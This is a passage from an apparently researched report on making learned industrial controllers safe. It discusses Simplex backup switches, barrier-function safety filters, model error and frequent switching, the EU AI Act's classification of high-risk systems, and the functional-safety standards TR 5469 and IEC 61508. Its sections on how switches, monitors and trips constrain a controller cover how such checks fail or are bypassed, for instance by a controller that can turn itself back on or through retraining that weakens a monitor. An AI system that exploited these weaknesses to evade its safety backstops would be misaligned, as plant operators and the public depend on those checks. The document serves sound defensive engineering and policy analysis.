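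4. **The controller has no control over the switch.** It must not be able to change the threshold, delay the check or turn itself back on.

Under these conditions, showing that the temperature stays below 32°C does not require assessing the particular learned controller. The change in the mix of demands that caused problems in the car simulation would be harmless here, because the threshold covers every demand the controller could create. Humidity and water pressure need their own limits and calculations.

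The third condition may be the hardest to maintain. In the trials, the conventional rules ran the plant every other day, so staff would soon have noticed a fault in them. In a permanent installation, the backup might stand idle for months while valves stick and operators forget how it behaves. Running the plant on the backup one day a week would use some extra energy but would test the equipment under real conditions.

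### Filters that alter a command as little as necessary

A Simplex switch replaces the learned controller completely, whereas a safety filter, like the one on the simulated drones, corrects individual commands. One common design uses a control barrier function, h(x), a number calculated from the state x of the plant. It is positive when the plant is safely inside its limits, zero at the boundary and negative outside. For the server room it could be

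h = 32 − T

where T is the temperature. The filter accepts a command u only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is how fast h would change under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When the room is cool, h is large and may fall quickly. As the room nears its limit, the permitted rate of fall shrinks. At the limit itself, α(h) is zero and h may not fall any further, so a plant that starts within its limits stays there. If the controller's command u₀ fails the condition, the filter picks the closest one that passes:

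minimise (u − u₀)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Suppose the servers heat the room by 1.2°C a minute, the command u is the cooling in °C a minute, and α(h) = 0.1h. At 27°C, h is 5 and the temperature may rise by at most 0.5°C a minute, so u must be at least 0.7. If the controller outputs 0.9, the filter leaves it unchanged, and if it outputs 0.4, the filter raises it to 0.7. At 32°C, h is 0 and the temperature may not rise, so u must be at least 1.2.

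The guarantee holds only if there is always an available command that meets the condition. If the equipment can provide no more than 1.0, no command meets it above 30°C, and the filter cannot keep the room below its limit. The example also assumes that cooling responds immediately. If the response takes eight minutes, the filter has to apply the condition to the temperature predicted for eight minutes ahead.

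### Preventing false relay trips

A filter can also keep a controller from triggering protective systems unnecessarily. Mohamed, Kundur and Khalaf (2023), in *On the Use of Safety Critical Control for Cyber-Physical Security*, simulated an attack on a small power grid in rural Ontario. The attacker corrupted the signals that regulate frequency and made a generator's output oscillate. In one case the frequency changed so fast that a protective relay would have disconnected the generator, although the generator had no physical fault.

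The filter ran at the generator and used local measurements that an attacker would find hard to corrupt. It predicted the frequency and its rate of change a quarter of a second ahead, and altered the command only if a relay might trip. This kept both quantities within the relay limits, and a smaller α kept the generator further from those limits. The filter did not intervene against weaker attacks, and it did not hinder recovery from a sudden increase in load or a short circuit.

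The study did not involve a learned controller, but the barrier condition depends only on the command and the state of the plant, so it should treat a bad command from a neural network the same way as one from an attacker. However, the filter needs the real relay settings, which the Spanish grid operators often lacked.

### Model error, lost savings and frequent switching

Both methods depend on a model of the plant, and the model may be wrong. If the invented room can actually warm by 0.6°C a minute, switching at 28°C lets it reach 32.8°C. With the filter, if the servers produce 1.4°C of heating a minute but the filter's model uses 1.2°C, a controller that always commands too little cooling can hold the room at 34°C.

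Engineers can add a safety margin by measuring the worst rate of temperature rise in a controlled test, with reduced cooling under heavy load, and then assuming a somewhat higher rate. Mohamed and colleagues built their filter on a simple linear model, and it still worked when they tested it on a more detailed simulation. This is encouraging, though the result may not hold on a real power grid. Luo and colleagues used the disagreement between several neural networks, which is a weaker safeguard because networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake and therefore agree.

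A wide margin reduces performance. Zhan and colleagues' controller had to keep the cold air below 25°C, so a room it controlled might often be above 24°C. With the lower threshold in the invented example, the backup would take over during those hours and the learned controller would save nothing. Zhang and colleagues concede that moving an action to the nearest safe one can also reduce performance. They therefore simulate several safe alternatives and choose the best.

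Changing the plant may recover more of the savings. If wiring prevents the controller from stopping the second chiller, the threshold returns to 28°C. Halving the time the backup needs to restore cooling, perhaps by keeping spare pumps running, has the same effect even when the controller can stop both chillers. The owner can use this kind of analysis to work out how much each permission given to the controller reduces the savings, which may be a good reason to withhold some permissions.

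The last objection is that if a controller keeps approaching the threshold, the switch might pass control back and forth, which would wear out chillers and disturb the plant. Engineers usually prevent this by returning control at a lower temperature than the one that triggers the backup. For example, the backup might take over at 28°C and keep control until the room has stayed below 25°C for two hours. A gradual transfer, like Google's, also reduces the disturbance, but any extra time it takes must count towards the eight minutes.

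Frequent switching also matters for safety, because the backup can fail at each transfer. If it fails one time in 1,000 and the controller forces a transfer every day, the room overheats about once every three years on average. The bounding analysis does not limit the number of transfers, but the owner can. Under Trane's rule, somebody had to turn the learned controller back on by hand. If the owner allows at most 12 of these restarts a year, the room overheats on average no more than about once every 83 years, however badly the controller behaves.

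## The EU AI Act and controllers that only optimise

A company that installs a learned controller in the European Union may face legal duties under the AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024 and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. In critical infrastructure, AI is high-risk only if it counts as a "safety component", and it is disputable whether a controller that only saves energy can be one. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission interprets the term narrowly for power grids and broadly for gas boilers.

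### Two routes to high-risk status

The infrastructure route is set out in Article 6(2) and point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. It covers AI intended as a safety component in running essential digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying electricity, heating, gas or water. Such components are covered because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale and seriously disrupt social and economic life, according to Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles.

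Chemical plants are not on the list, so a column like the one at Yokkaichi would fall outside it. The European Commission also excludes safety components in nuclear energy production, because separate treaties and laws govern nuclear power. The ordinary electrical parts of a nuclear station could still be included. A learned version of the feedwater controllers in Issue A-47 would probably fall outside the list too, but power grids and data centres are covered.

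The product route, under Article 6(1), covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, pressure vessel or gas appliance, or is itself such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it complies with the law before sale. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Artificial intelligence*, calls the Commission's reading of this condition expansive. That reading includes some products whose manufacturers may skip the outside body if they follow official standards.

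Both routes rely on Article 3(14), which defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function (the purpose test) or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety, or property (the failure test). The heated tank's float switch would meet the purpose test. The level controller would not, but it could meet the failure test, because a malfunction can make the tank overflow.

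### What the Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this definition with effect from 27 July 2026. It kept the wording of both tests and added one clause, under which a component fulfils a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property.

According to Recital 7 of the Omnibus, the old definition of a safety component was unclear and might have made too many systems high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, determines the system's purpose. A system meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function. It is therefore clearer than before that an energy-saving controller is not a safety component by purpose. However, the recital does not narrow the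 failure test, so the controller can still be a safety component because of what happens when it goes wrong.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 on the infrastructure route and from 2 August 2028 on the product route. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay if the standards are late again.

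A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a change of design. Retraining can change every parameter in the network while leaving its structure the same, and in the simulated car this was enough to make protection less effective. If regulators looked only at the structure, an operator could install a controller in November 2027 and retrain it for years without taking on any of the duties.

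### The physical-integrity test

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, three and a half months late. The consultation closed on 23 July. In early September the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* web page still referred to draft guidelines, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow it.

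For infrastructure, the European Commission asks whether an AI system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would injure people or damage property. It lists six functions that qualify:

- detecting dangerous situations
- detecting the need for maintenance that prevents them
- preventing harm
- controlling or limiting harm
- mitigating its consequences, for instance by a safe stop
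- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function

Systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise do not qualify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing for operators, calls the result a "narrow gateway".

The test has a basis in Recital 55, which describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. This is close to the engineering definition of a protective system, and a voltage controller that a grid relies on all day does not fit this description well. The draft is narrower than the recital in one respect, since protecting people counts only if the system does so by protecting the infrastructure.

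The Commission also wants assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. It does not explain how this should affect the result, but presumably AI is less likely to count as a safety component when something else provides the protection. This repeats the assumption behind separate assessment, that the AI cannot defeat the backup. The high-level trip at Browns Ferry would have looked like a good backup, even though it shared a pipe with the feedwater controller.

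The last condition is that a system is high-risk only if a national government has identified the company using it as a critical entity under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. Operators do not have to tell suppliers whether they have been identified, so the Commission suggests that operators require compliance in their purchase contracts.

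This condition makes sense for one large plant whose loss would matter. It works less well where many small plants respond alike to the same disturbance, as they did in the Iberian blackout. Thousands of small solar plants could run identical learned controllers without any of their owners being a critical entity.

### The Commission's examples

The draft applies the test to a long list of systems. The table gives the examples closest to the control of physical equipment.

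| AI system | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It has a direct impact on road safety |
| Analyses traffic to improve its flow | No | It provides insights but does not directly trigger changes |
| Detects anomalies in grid operation to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It concerns critical functions |
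| Warns a grid control centre of likely incidents | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act itself |
| Optimises a grid by forecasting demand | No | Core safety functions "are handled separately" |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to potential harm |

The imbalance example is the most revealing because the European Commission leaves the system out of the category while accepting that a faulty forecast could mislead grid operators and market traders, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. This is defensible, since people or reserve plants may correct the error before it causes a blackout. But disruption on that scale is one of the two reasons Recital 55 gives for having the category.

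The reason given for the demand forecaster would exclude far more than forecasts if regulators applied it generally. Almost every industrial controller has separate protection, so its core safety functions are also "handled separately". The same is commonly true of traffic lights, which have independent monitoring to prevent green signals in conflicting directions. The Commission puts the AI that adjusts the lights in the high-risk category and does not mention this monitoring.

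Whether the AI operates equipment better explains the traffic examples, where the AI that changes the lights is high-risk and the AI that only analyses the flow is not. None of the electricity examples involves AI that operates equipment, so they do not settle how the Commission would treat a controller that does.

Even this distinction does not fit the anomaly detectors. One is high-risk although it only supports decisions. Another also looks for anomalies while a grid is operating, but it is not high-risk, because a human operator checks what it finds. Elsewhere in the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within a listed use. A live translation tool for transport staff is high-risk because it contributes to safety, though that link seems looser than the one between an imbalance forecast and a blackout.

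### A gas boiler and a power grid

In the draft's product chapter, the European Commission reaches a different result for an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. It says that saving energy is not a safety function, but that the optimiser is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could cause carbon monoxide poisoning, fire or an explosion. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, as long as the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill.

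The same chapter treats lift-door timing, lane assistance in cars and the aiming of agricultural sprays in the same way. A malfunction must be more than a theoretical possibility. It counts as dangerous if it puts a product into an unsafe state, keeps it there or "prevents a protective response". That phrase would cover a controller that keeps a heater on after the protective system trips, and one that shares a failing sensor with that system.

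In the infrastructure chapter, the Commission leaves out the failure test and says that AI is a safety component only if it performs one of the six safety functions. A burner optimiser in a home could therefore be high-risk, while one doing the same job in a district heating plant would not be, unless a product law covered the plant's burner.

The two readings could still be compatible if the Act gave a reason to treat infrastructure differently from products. The word "intended" in Annex III's reference to AI intended to be used as a safety component does not provide one. Article 6(1) uses the same word for products, and the Commission does not read it there as excluding the failure test.

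Recital 55 gives a better reason, because it describes safety components in infrastructure by what they protect. The definition of a safety component also refers to a component "of a product or of an AI system", and a power grid is neither, so anyone applying the definition to infrastructure has to adapt it. The recital is the natural place to look for help.

Even so, a recital explains a law and cannot override its articles. Article 3(14) contains no exception for infrastructure, and when lawmakers amended the article two months after the draft guidelines came out, they kept its failure test and did not limit it to products. The readings are therefore hard to reconcile with a single definition, although the Commission could cite the recital in support of its narrow reading. The final guidelines should at least explain the difference.

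### Classifying a learned voltage controller

Suppose a learned controller sets the reactive power of several large solar plants on a 400 kV grid. Its reward penalises energy losses, which tend to fall as the voltage rises, so it learns to hold the voltage at 430 kV. Relays trip neighbouring plants at 435 kV. When a line disconnects, the controller responds badly and the voltage reaches 436 kV. One plant trips, which raises the voltage further and trips more plants. The manual describes the product as a tool for reducing losses, and the operator is a critical entity.

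The supplier has a good argument that this is not a high-risk system:

- Its stated purpose is efficiency, which Recital 7 of the Omnibus says is not a safety function.
- The relays and automatic load shedding are separate from the controller, like the safety functions in the demand-forecasting example.
- The relays do protect the physical integrity of the plants by disconnecting them. What customers lose is their supply, and the imbalance example shows that a possible loss of supply is not enough.

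A regulator could answer each point. The failure test does not depend on the manual's contents, and a blackout endangers people who rely on powered medical equipment. The controller acts directly on grid equipment, as AI that adjusts traffic lights acts on the lights, whereas a forecast does not. Keeping the voltage within limits also prevents damage to grid equipment, so the controller arguably performs one of the six safety functions even if nobody bought it for that purpose. The relays do not provide a backup against a cascade, because each trip helps to spread it.

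The supplier could probably argue successfully under the draft guidelines that the controller is not high-risk. But the case for high-risk status looks stronger under the text of Article 3(14), provided someone can show that the cascade is a realistic possibility.

The European Commission lists instructions, technical documentation and promotional materials as evidence for the purpose test, and the system's architecture and its failure modes and effects as evidence for the failure test. An official could decide from the manual alone that the voltage controller has no safety function. To decide whether its failure is dangerous, engineers would have to simulate the controller, the relays and the grid together, because they could not tell from any one of them alone whether the voltage can reach 435 kV or what happens next. The failure test would therefore require some joint analysis just to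 classify the system.

The purpose test also gives suppliers a reason to claim less for their products. Software sold to prevent overvoltage is high-risk, while the same software sold by a competitor to reduce losses may not be. The European Commission warns that a disclaimer is not enough to avoid this classification when the rest of the marketing promotes a high-risk use, and national authorities can check how a supplier has classified its product. These safeguards should stop crude evasion, but they do not address suppliers who sincerely regard their product as an optimiser, which is probably the more common case.

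### How wide the category should be

The main argument for a narrow category is proportionality. Grid companies use many forecasting and planning tools, and almost any of them could contribute to a blackout through a long enough chain of events. If every such chain counted, most of these tools would be high-risk, and the cost might delay controllers that would make the grid safer. Businesses have pressed this concern about cost. The IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based companies were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules.

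Supporters of a narrow category can also point out that other rules already apply. Grid codes specify how plants must respond to voltage changes, and process-safety standards limit how much a site may rely on an ordinary controller. Issue A-47 also offers some support, since the NRC improved the protection against overfilling and left the feedwater controllers outside the safety rules.

The NRC precedent supports a narrow high-risk category less than it appears to, because the NRC chose its remedy after analysing the controllers and the protection together. A narrow category would adopt the remedy without requiring that analysis. Existing rules also leave gaps. For example, most of the Spanish plants that ran at a fixed power factor complied with the rules that applied to them. The European Union lists unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness as risks specific to AI, and says that the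 Act adds to product law by addressing them. Those added requirements do not apply to an optimiser outside the high-risk category.

For products, the Omnibus lets the Commission switch off individual duties where product law already gives equal or better protection, while the system remains high-risk. This does not apply to the infrastructure route. Extending it there would address the complaint about duplicate rules better than excluding controllers altogether.

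A reasonable compromise would apply the failure test to AI that moves equipment directly, but not to AI that only forecasts or advises. This would fit the traffic examples and exclude most planning tools. It would miss a forecast that operators follow without thinking, but regulators could ask whether anyone ever overrides the forecast.

### What high-risk status would require

The duties for high-risk systems are in Articles 8 to 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack, and the provider must keep monitoring it after sale. An operator who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become subject to the provider's duties.

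Providers of infrastructure systems check their own compliance. The European Union currently plans to use outside assessors for only one of the uses in Annex III, biometrics. If the voltage controller were classed as high-risk, its provider would therefore have to produce a file that regulators can inspect, but the controller would not need an independent test before installation.

None of these duties expressly requires a joint assessment of controller and protection. The risk management duty comes close, since a careful provider could hardly estimate the risk of a cascade without including the relays. Article 15 also requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. A regulator could use it to demand simulations with the real relay settings, but a provider might claim to comply by showing that the controller still works after losing a signal. The provider may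 not have the relay settings, which belong to the grid operator and the owners of other plants.

In the draft, the European Commission does treat several AI systems that work towards one high-risk purpose as a single system, so that suppliers cannot escape the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules. This would cover a learned controller combined with a learned monitor if together they served such a purpose, but not a learned controller combined with an ordinary relay, because the relay is not AI.

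Only the product route includes something like a joint assessment. Under that route, the European Commission says that a safety component should be evaluated as part of the product's overall safety assessment. This is practical for a gas boiler, because a test laboratory can put the burner, the optimiser and the flame detector on one bench and see what happens when the optimiser fails. Nobody sells a power grid as a product, so no such assessment exists that could include its voltage controller.

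## Guidance for operators and safety standards on AI in industrial control

Even if the AI Act's strict duties do not cover an energy-saving controller, the plant's owner has to decide how to install it safely. Government agencies have published advice on this, and standards committees are revising the rules for safety equipment to account for AI.

The main guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and run physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance with agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It is voluntary and focuses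 on machine learning, large language models and AI agents.

### Four principles for operators

Under the first principle, "Understand AI", operators should learn how AI can fail and train their staff accordingly. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The agencies want staff to practise checking the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

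The second principle is to consider whether AI suits the task, since an established technology may be enough. Operators should also ask suppliers to disclose the AI components in their products and to provide a way to switch AI features off. Suppliers should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give bad advice or act inappropriately.

The third principle covers governance and testing. Operators should test the AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic non-production systems, including hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real control equipment is connected to a simulated process. They should move the AI into the working plant for further tests only after these stages.

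The fourth principle is oversight. Operators should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, define limits for safe behaviour and prepare a fallback.

Both detailed examples concern predictive maintenance. In one, a fictional company wants software that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead, and the stated risk is that the company might replace equipment too early. In the other, the software can read plant data but cannot change anything. A controller that moves valves is a much harder case because it can create a demand on the protective system within minutes.

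### Bypasses, drift and failsafes

In their introduction, the agencies name safety-process bypasses as a significant risk. They explain this risk mainly in terms of attackers, who could manipulate an AI system's data, model or software so that it bypasses safety measures. They list secure development, careful integration and testing as remedies. Uber's bypass at Tempe involved no attacker, so securing the software would not have prevented it.

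A model drifts when it becomes less accurate as its input data diverge from its training data, perhaps because the plant has changed. The agencies advise operators to watch for drift, update models regularly with new plant data and validate them in simulation before deployment. This advice is sensible for accuracy, but every update produces a new controller, which may place a different mix of demands on the protective system. If the simulation contains only the process and the controller, an operator could confirm that the new version holds the tank level more steadily without learning that its remaining overfills are faster.

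The agencies want every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that can return it to conventional automation or manual control. They advise operators to set thresholds for switching, and to cover the AI's possible failures in their existing safety and emergency procedures. The guidance contains no method for choosing a threshold. In the hypothetical server room, an operator who guessed the switching temperature could easily have set it too high.

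The agencies hold people, not AI, responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and they acknowledge that problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes control logic by itself, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors as triggers for a person to step in.

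Having a person approve or correct a controller's actions could work for a tank that takes half an hour to fill. In Spain, the three largest losses of generation before the grid collapsed came within about 20 seconds, which left no useful time for a person to intervene.

The firmest restriction is on language models. CISA and ASD's ACSC say they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because they are unreliable and tend to invent plausible but false information. The agencies expect language models to be used mostly on business networks and predictive models closer to the equipment. The restriction has little effect on controllers like the ones at Yokkaichi or in the data centres, which are not language models and make no decisions assigned to safety equipment.

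The guidance does not ask operators to test a controller and its protection together. It comes close when it says that AI inevitably creates new failure states for the whole system, and when it asks for tests of safety effects such as delays and incompatibility with other equipment. But an operator could do all of this on a test rig without trips. Adding trips would be a modest extension of the hardware-in-the-loop tests, provided the rig also simulates the physics. The agencies mention that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not need to be modelled, but a joint test must model them because a trip's success depends on how fast the liquid is rising.

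### Where a learned controller fits in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Engineers who build safety equipment rely on standards more than on government guidance. *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, is a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that offers information and sets no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text in June 2024, and the report was still current in August 2026.

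TR 5469 gives an example classification scheme with six usage levels, based on how the AI relates to the safety function. The applications in the last column illustrate the levels using the heated tank.

| Usage level | Relationship to the safety function | Application to the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the protective system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to close the shut-off valve |
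| A2 | Part of the protective system, but unable to make those decisions | A neural network looks for signs that the float switch is wearing out |
| B1 | Used only to develop the protective system, whose resulting function can decide automatically | AI helps to write the trip's software |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | AI helps to design a display that tells operators about the float switch |
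| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned level controller |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | AI on an isolated computer forecasts solvent prices |

Level C matters most for learned controllers. Its example is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which almost any process controller does. Even with separate wiring and computers, the tank's controller is not in level D, because it can still affect the protective system through the liquid in the tank.

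On a strict reading of "control of behaviour", the controller stays in level C even with a narrow inlet pipe, until something also limits the number of demands on the trip. The controller could still cause more demands than before, and the float switch could stick on any of them. An owner might reasonably argue for level D, since the narrow pipe would mean that the trip always closes in time.

The level matters because of a second scale, which rates the technology itself:

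- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers AI that existing standards handle only partly, but for which additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III covers AI for which no known set of methods is sufficient.

Deep-learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. At level D, ordinary risk-reduction methods apply to every class. At level C, a class II controller must meet additional requirements, and TR 5469 offers no known way to make a class III controller acceptable. Read literally, the scheme would require the owner of a class III controller either to isolate it so well that it cannot affect protection or not to install it. The scheme is only an example in an advisory document, so it does not bind owners, but it is stricter than most published deployments would suggest.

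Levels A to C also assume that learning stops before the AI goes into service, and only level D allows learning during operation. A controller that kept adjusting itself on a live column would therefore need complete isolation from the safety function, which seems impossible when it controls the same column. The daily retraining in the commercial buildings is harder to classify, because each version could remain unchanged while it ran, but the system as a whole was learning from the plant it controlled.

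The scheme has a gap because its example for level C mentions the demand rate but not the kinds of demand. In the simulated car, the demand rate fell after training, but the monitor became less effective. The phrase "indirect impact" is broad enough to include this, but an assessor who took the example as the definition could approve the retrained driver because of its lower demand rate.

### The successor specification and the new edition of IEC 61508

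ISO and IEC are replacing the advice in TR 5469 with a technical specification, TS 22440, which contains requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope still covers AI inside safety functions, AI used to develop them, and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. A learned controller backed by an ordinary trip falls in the last category. The specification was still incomplete in spring 2026, when comments closed on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives application examples.

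TS 22440 matters more than most specifications because of its link to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment. Other standards build on it, including IEC 61511 for process plants. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC (2026) lists the third edition of Part 1 as still in development after voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026. The software part had reached the same stage. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, which fits the timing of the vote.

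IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft sent out for voting in February 2025, sorts AI into the same three classes as TR 5469. It applies to class I directly and to class II in combination with TS 22440. It excludes class III, but a safety integrity level can still apply to the hardware that runs class III AI. The wording may have changed since then, though the summary of the final text lists a clarification about AI among the changes.

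The draft covers systems that carry out safety functions, so its rules for AI do not apply to a learned controller with no safety duty, whatever the class of its software. The controller's failures still belong in the hazard analysis, because functional safety, as IEC 61508 defines it, concerns the equipment and its control system as well as the protection. HSE takes the same approach when it limits the failure rate that a site can claim for an ordinary controller.

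According to the introduction to the IEC standard, a safety strategy must consider all the safety-related systems in combination, as well as the parts of each one. This is a form of joint assessment, but it covers the protective layers and omits the controller that creates the demands on them.

IEC lists new requirements in the software part for regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that everything else still works. These requirements apply if an engineer alters one line of the trip's software, but not if the owner retrains the level controller and the trip's coverage falls from 0.99 to 0.95, because the safety software has not changed.

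Nuclear regulators classify AI systems differently. In September 2024 the regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published a joint paper on developing AI systems for nuclear applications, which distinguishes the systems by how serious a failure would be and how much they do without a person. A learned feedwater controller would rank high for autonomy. Judging how serious its failures would be requires knowing whether the high-level trip would still work. At Browns Ferry, finding that out took a failure analysis of the controller, the trip and the pipes between them.

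### The argument for relying on separation

None of these documents settles whether an owner may assume that a controller and its protection are separate or must show that they are. Each side has mostly not answered the other directly, so the replies below draw on their published arguments.

Among bodies that have considered learned controllers, Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries comes closest to saying that separate protection is enough if it keeps the equipment safe whatever the learned component does. HSE takes a similar position on ordinary controllers but sets conditions on independence and the claimed failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby's analysis of two-channel systems provides the theory.

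The strongest argument against joint assessment is that safety engineers' time is better spent on the trip. If the trip copes with any behaviour of the controller, engineers need to examine it thoroughly only once, and the owner can then update the controller freely. Owners will make fewer updates if each one requires a joint assessment, and some of the updates they postpone would have fixed a dangerous response or closed a security hole. Engineers would also have to repeat the assessment throughout the controller's life if, as the National Academies committee expects, such systems need repeated retraining.

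Invented figures can illustrate how much work it could take to reassess a controller after each update. Suppose a plant has a library of 1,000 simulated disturbances and runs each new controller through all of them, with and without protection. At ten minutes a run, this takes 333 hours of computing, or about seven hours on 50 processors. Suppose also that 20 disturbances produce a demand on the protective system that the old controller would have avoided, and that an engineer needs two hours to examine each one. The review then takes 40 hours, which is one week of work a year if the controller changes annually. Weekly updates would occupy one engineer full-time, and daily updates would occupy seven.

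Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli concede the extra work but answer that the method requiring less work can give the wrong result, as it did in their simulation. The December 2025 guidance already calls for operators to validate updated models in simulation, so the extra work is mainly the trips in the simulator and the engineer's review. If a bounding analysis covers every action available to the controller, most updates need no new assessment of coverage.

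Supporters of separation could accept that last point, since it is close to what the Japanese ministries say. The difficulty is the phrase "whatever the component does", because even a float switch that works perfectly does not keep the tank safe if the controller can fill it at 10 millimetres a second. Somebody has to establish how fast the controller can fill the tank, which requires examining the controller's valves, the pipe and the trip together at least once.

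### The argument for showing separation at each plant

Terrosi and colleagues take the most demanding position on the other side, calling for a joint quantitative assessment every time a learned component changes. Popov and Strigini's analysis of checkers supports them. Leveson and Thomas reach a related conclusion for a different reason, which is that an analyst who studied only the protective system would miss conflicts between controllers. The NRC's Issue A-47 is the main precedent in heavy industry.

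Their best argument is that systems that complied with separation rules have turned out to depend on each other. The shared pipe at Browns Ferry broke no rule, and Murphy and colleagues found many other unplanned connections at US nuclear plants. Spain's automatic load shedding also met its requirements. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about cyberattacks in the preprint *Safety Graph* (2026). Using a combined model, they found a failure path that was missing from models without safety responses.

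These examples show that compliance with separation rules is weak evidence of independence. They give less support to the view that owners should assess every update, because Browns Ferry's shared pipe would have been just as dangerous with any controller, and one good inspection would have found it.

The most serious objection is the reason Partlow gave for closing Issue A-17, that even a full search might miss most of the hidden interactions. A simulator has the same problem, because it contains only the connections its designers knew about. An owner could spend a week on each update, produce a long report and become more confident than the evidence justifies. Learned controllers have also shown little sign of such interactions so far. The companies at Yokkaichi and the researchers in the Chinese data centre report no dangerous failures, and the clearest measurement of falling coverage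 comes from a simulated car that crashed every few kilometres.

The operating record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few years at one plant reveal little about rare failures. Partlow's objection is stronger, but it also counts against assuming independence. If a careful search cannot find most interactions, an owner who has not searched has even less reason to believe there are none.

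Both sides agree that the hardware should be separate and that somebody should list the controller's dangerous failures. They disagree about what an owner must do when the controller changes but the protective equipment stays the same. HSE wants sites to verify after a modification that the safety function still works. An engineer could do this for the tank by lifting the float and watching the valve close. The test would succeed with every version of the controller, including one that can overfill the tank too quickly for the valve to close in time.
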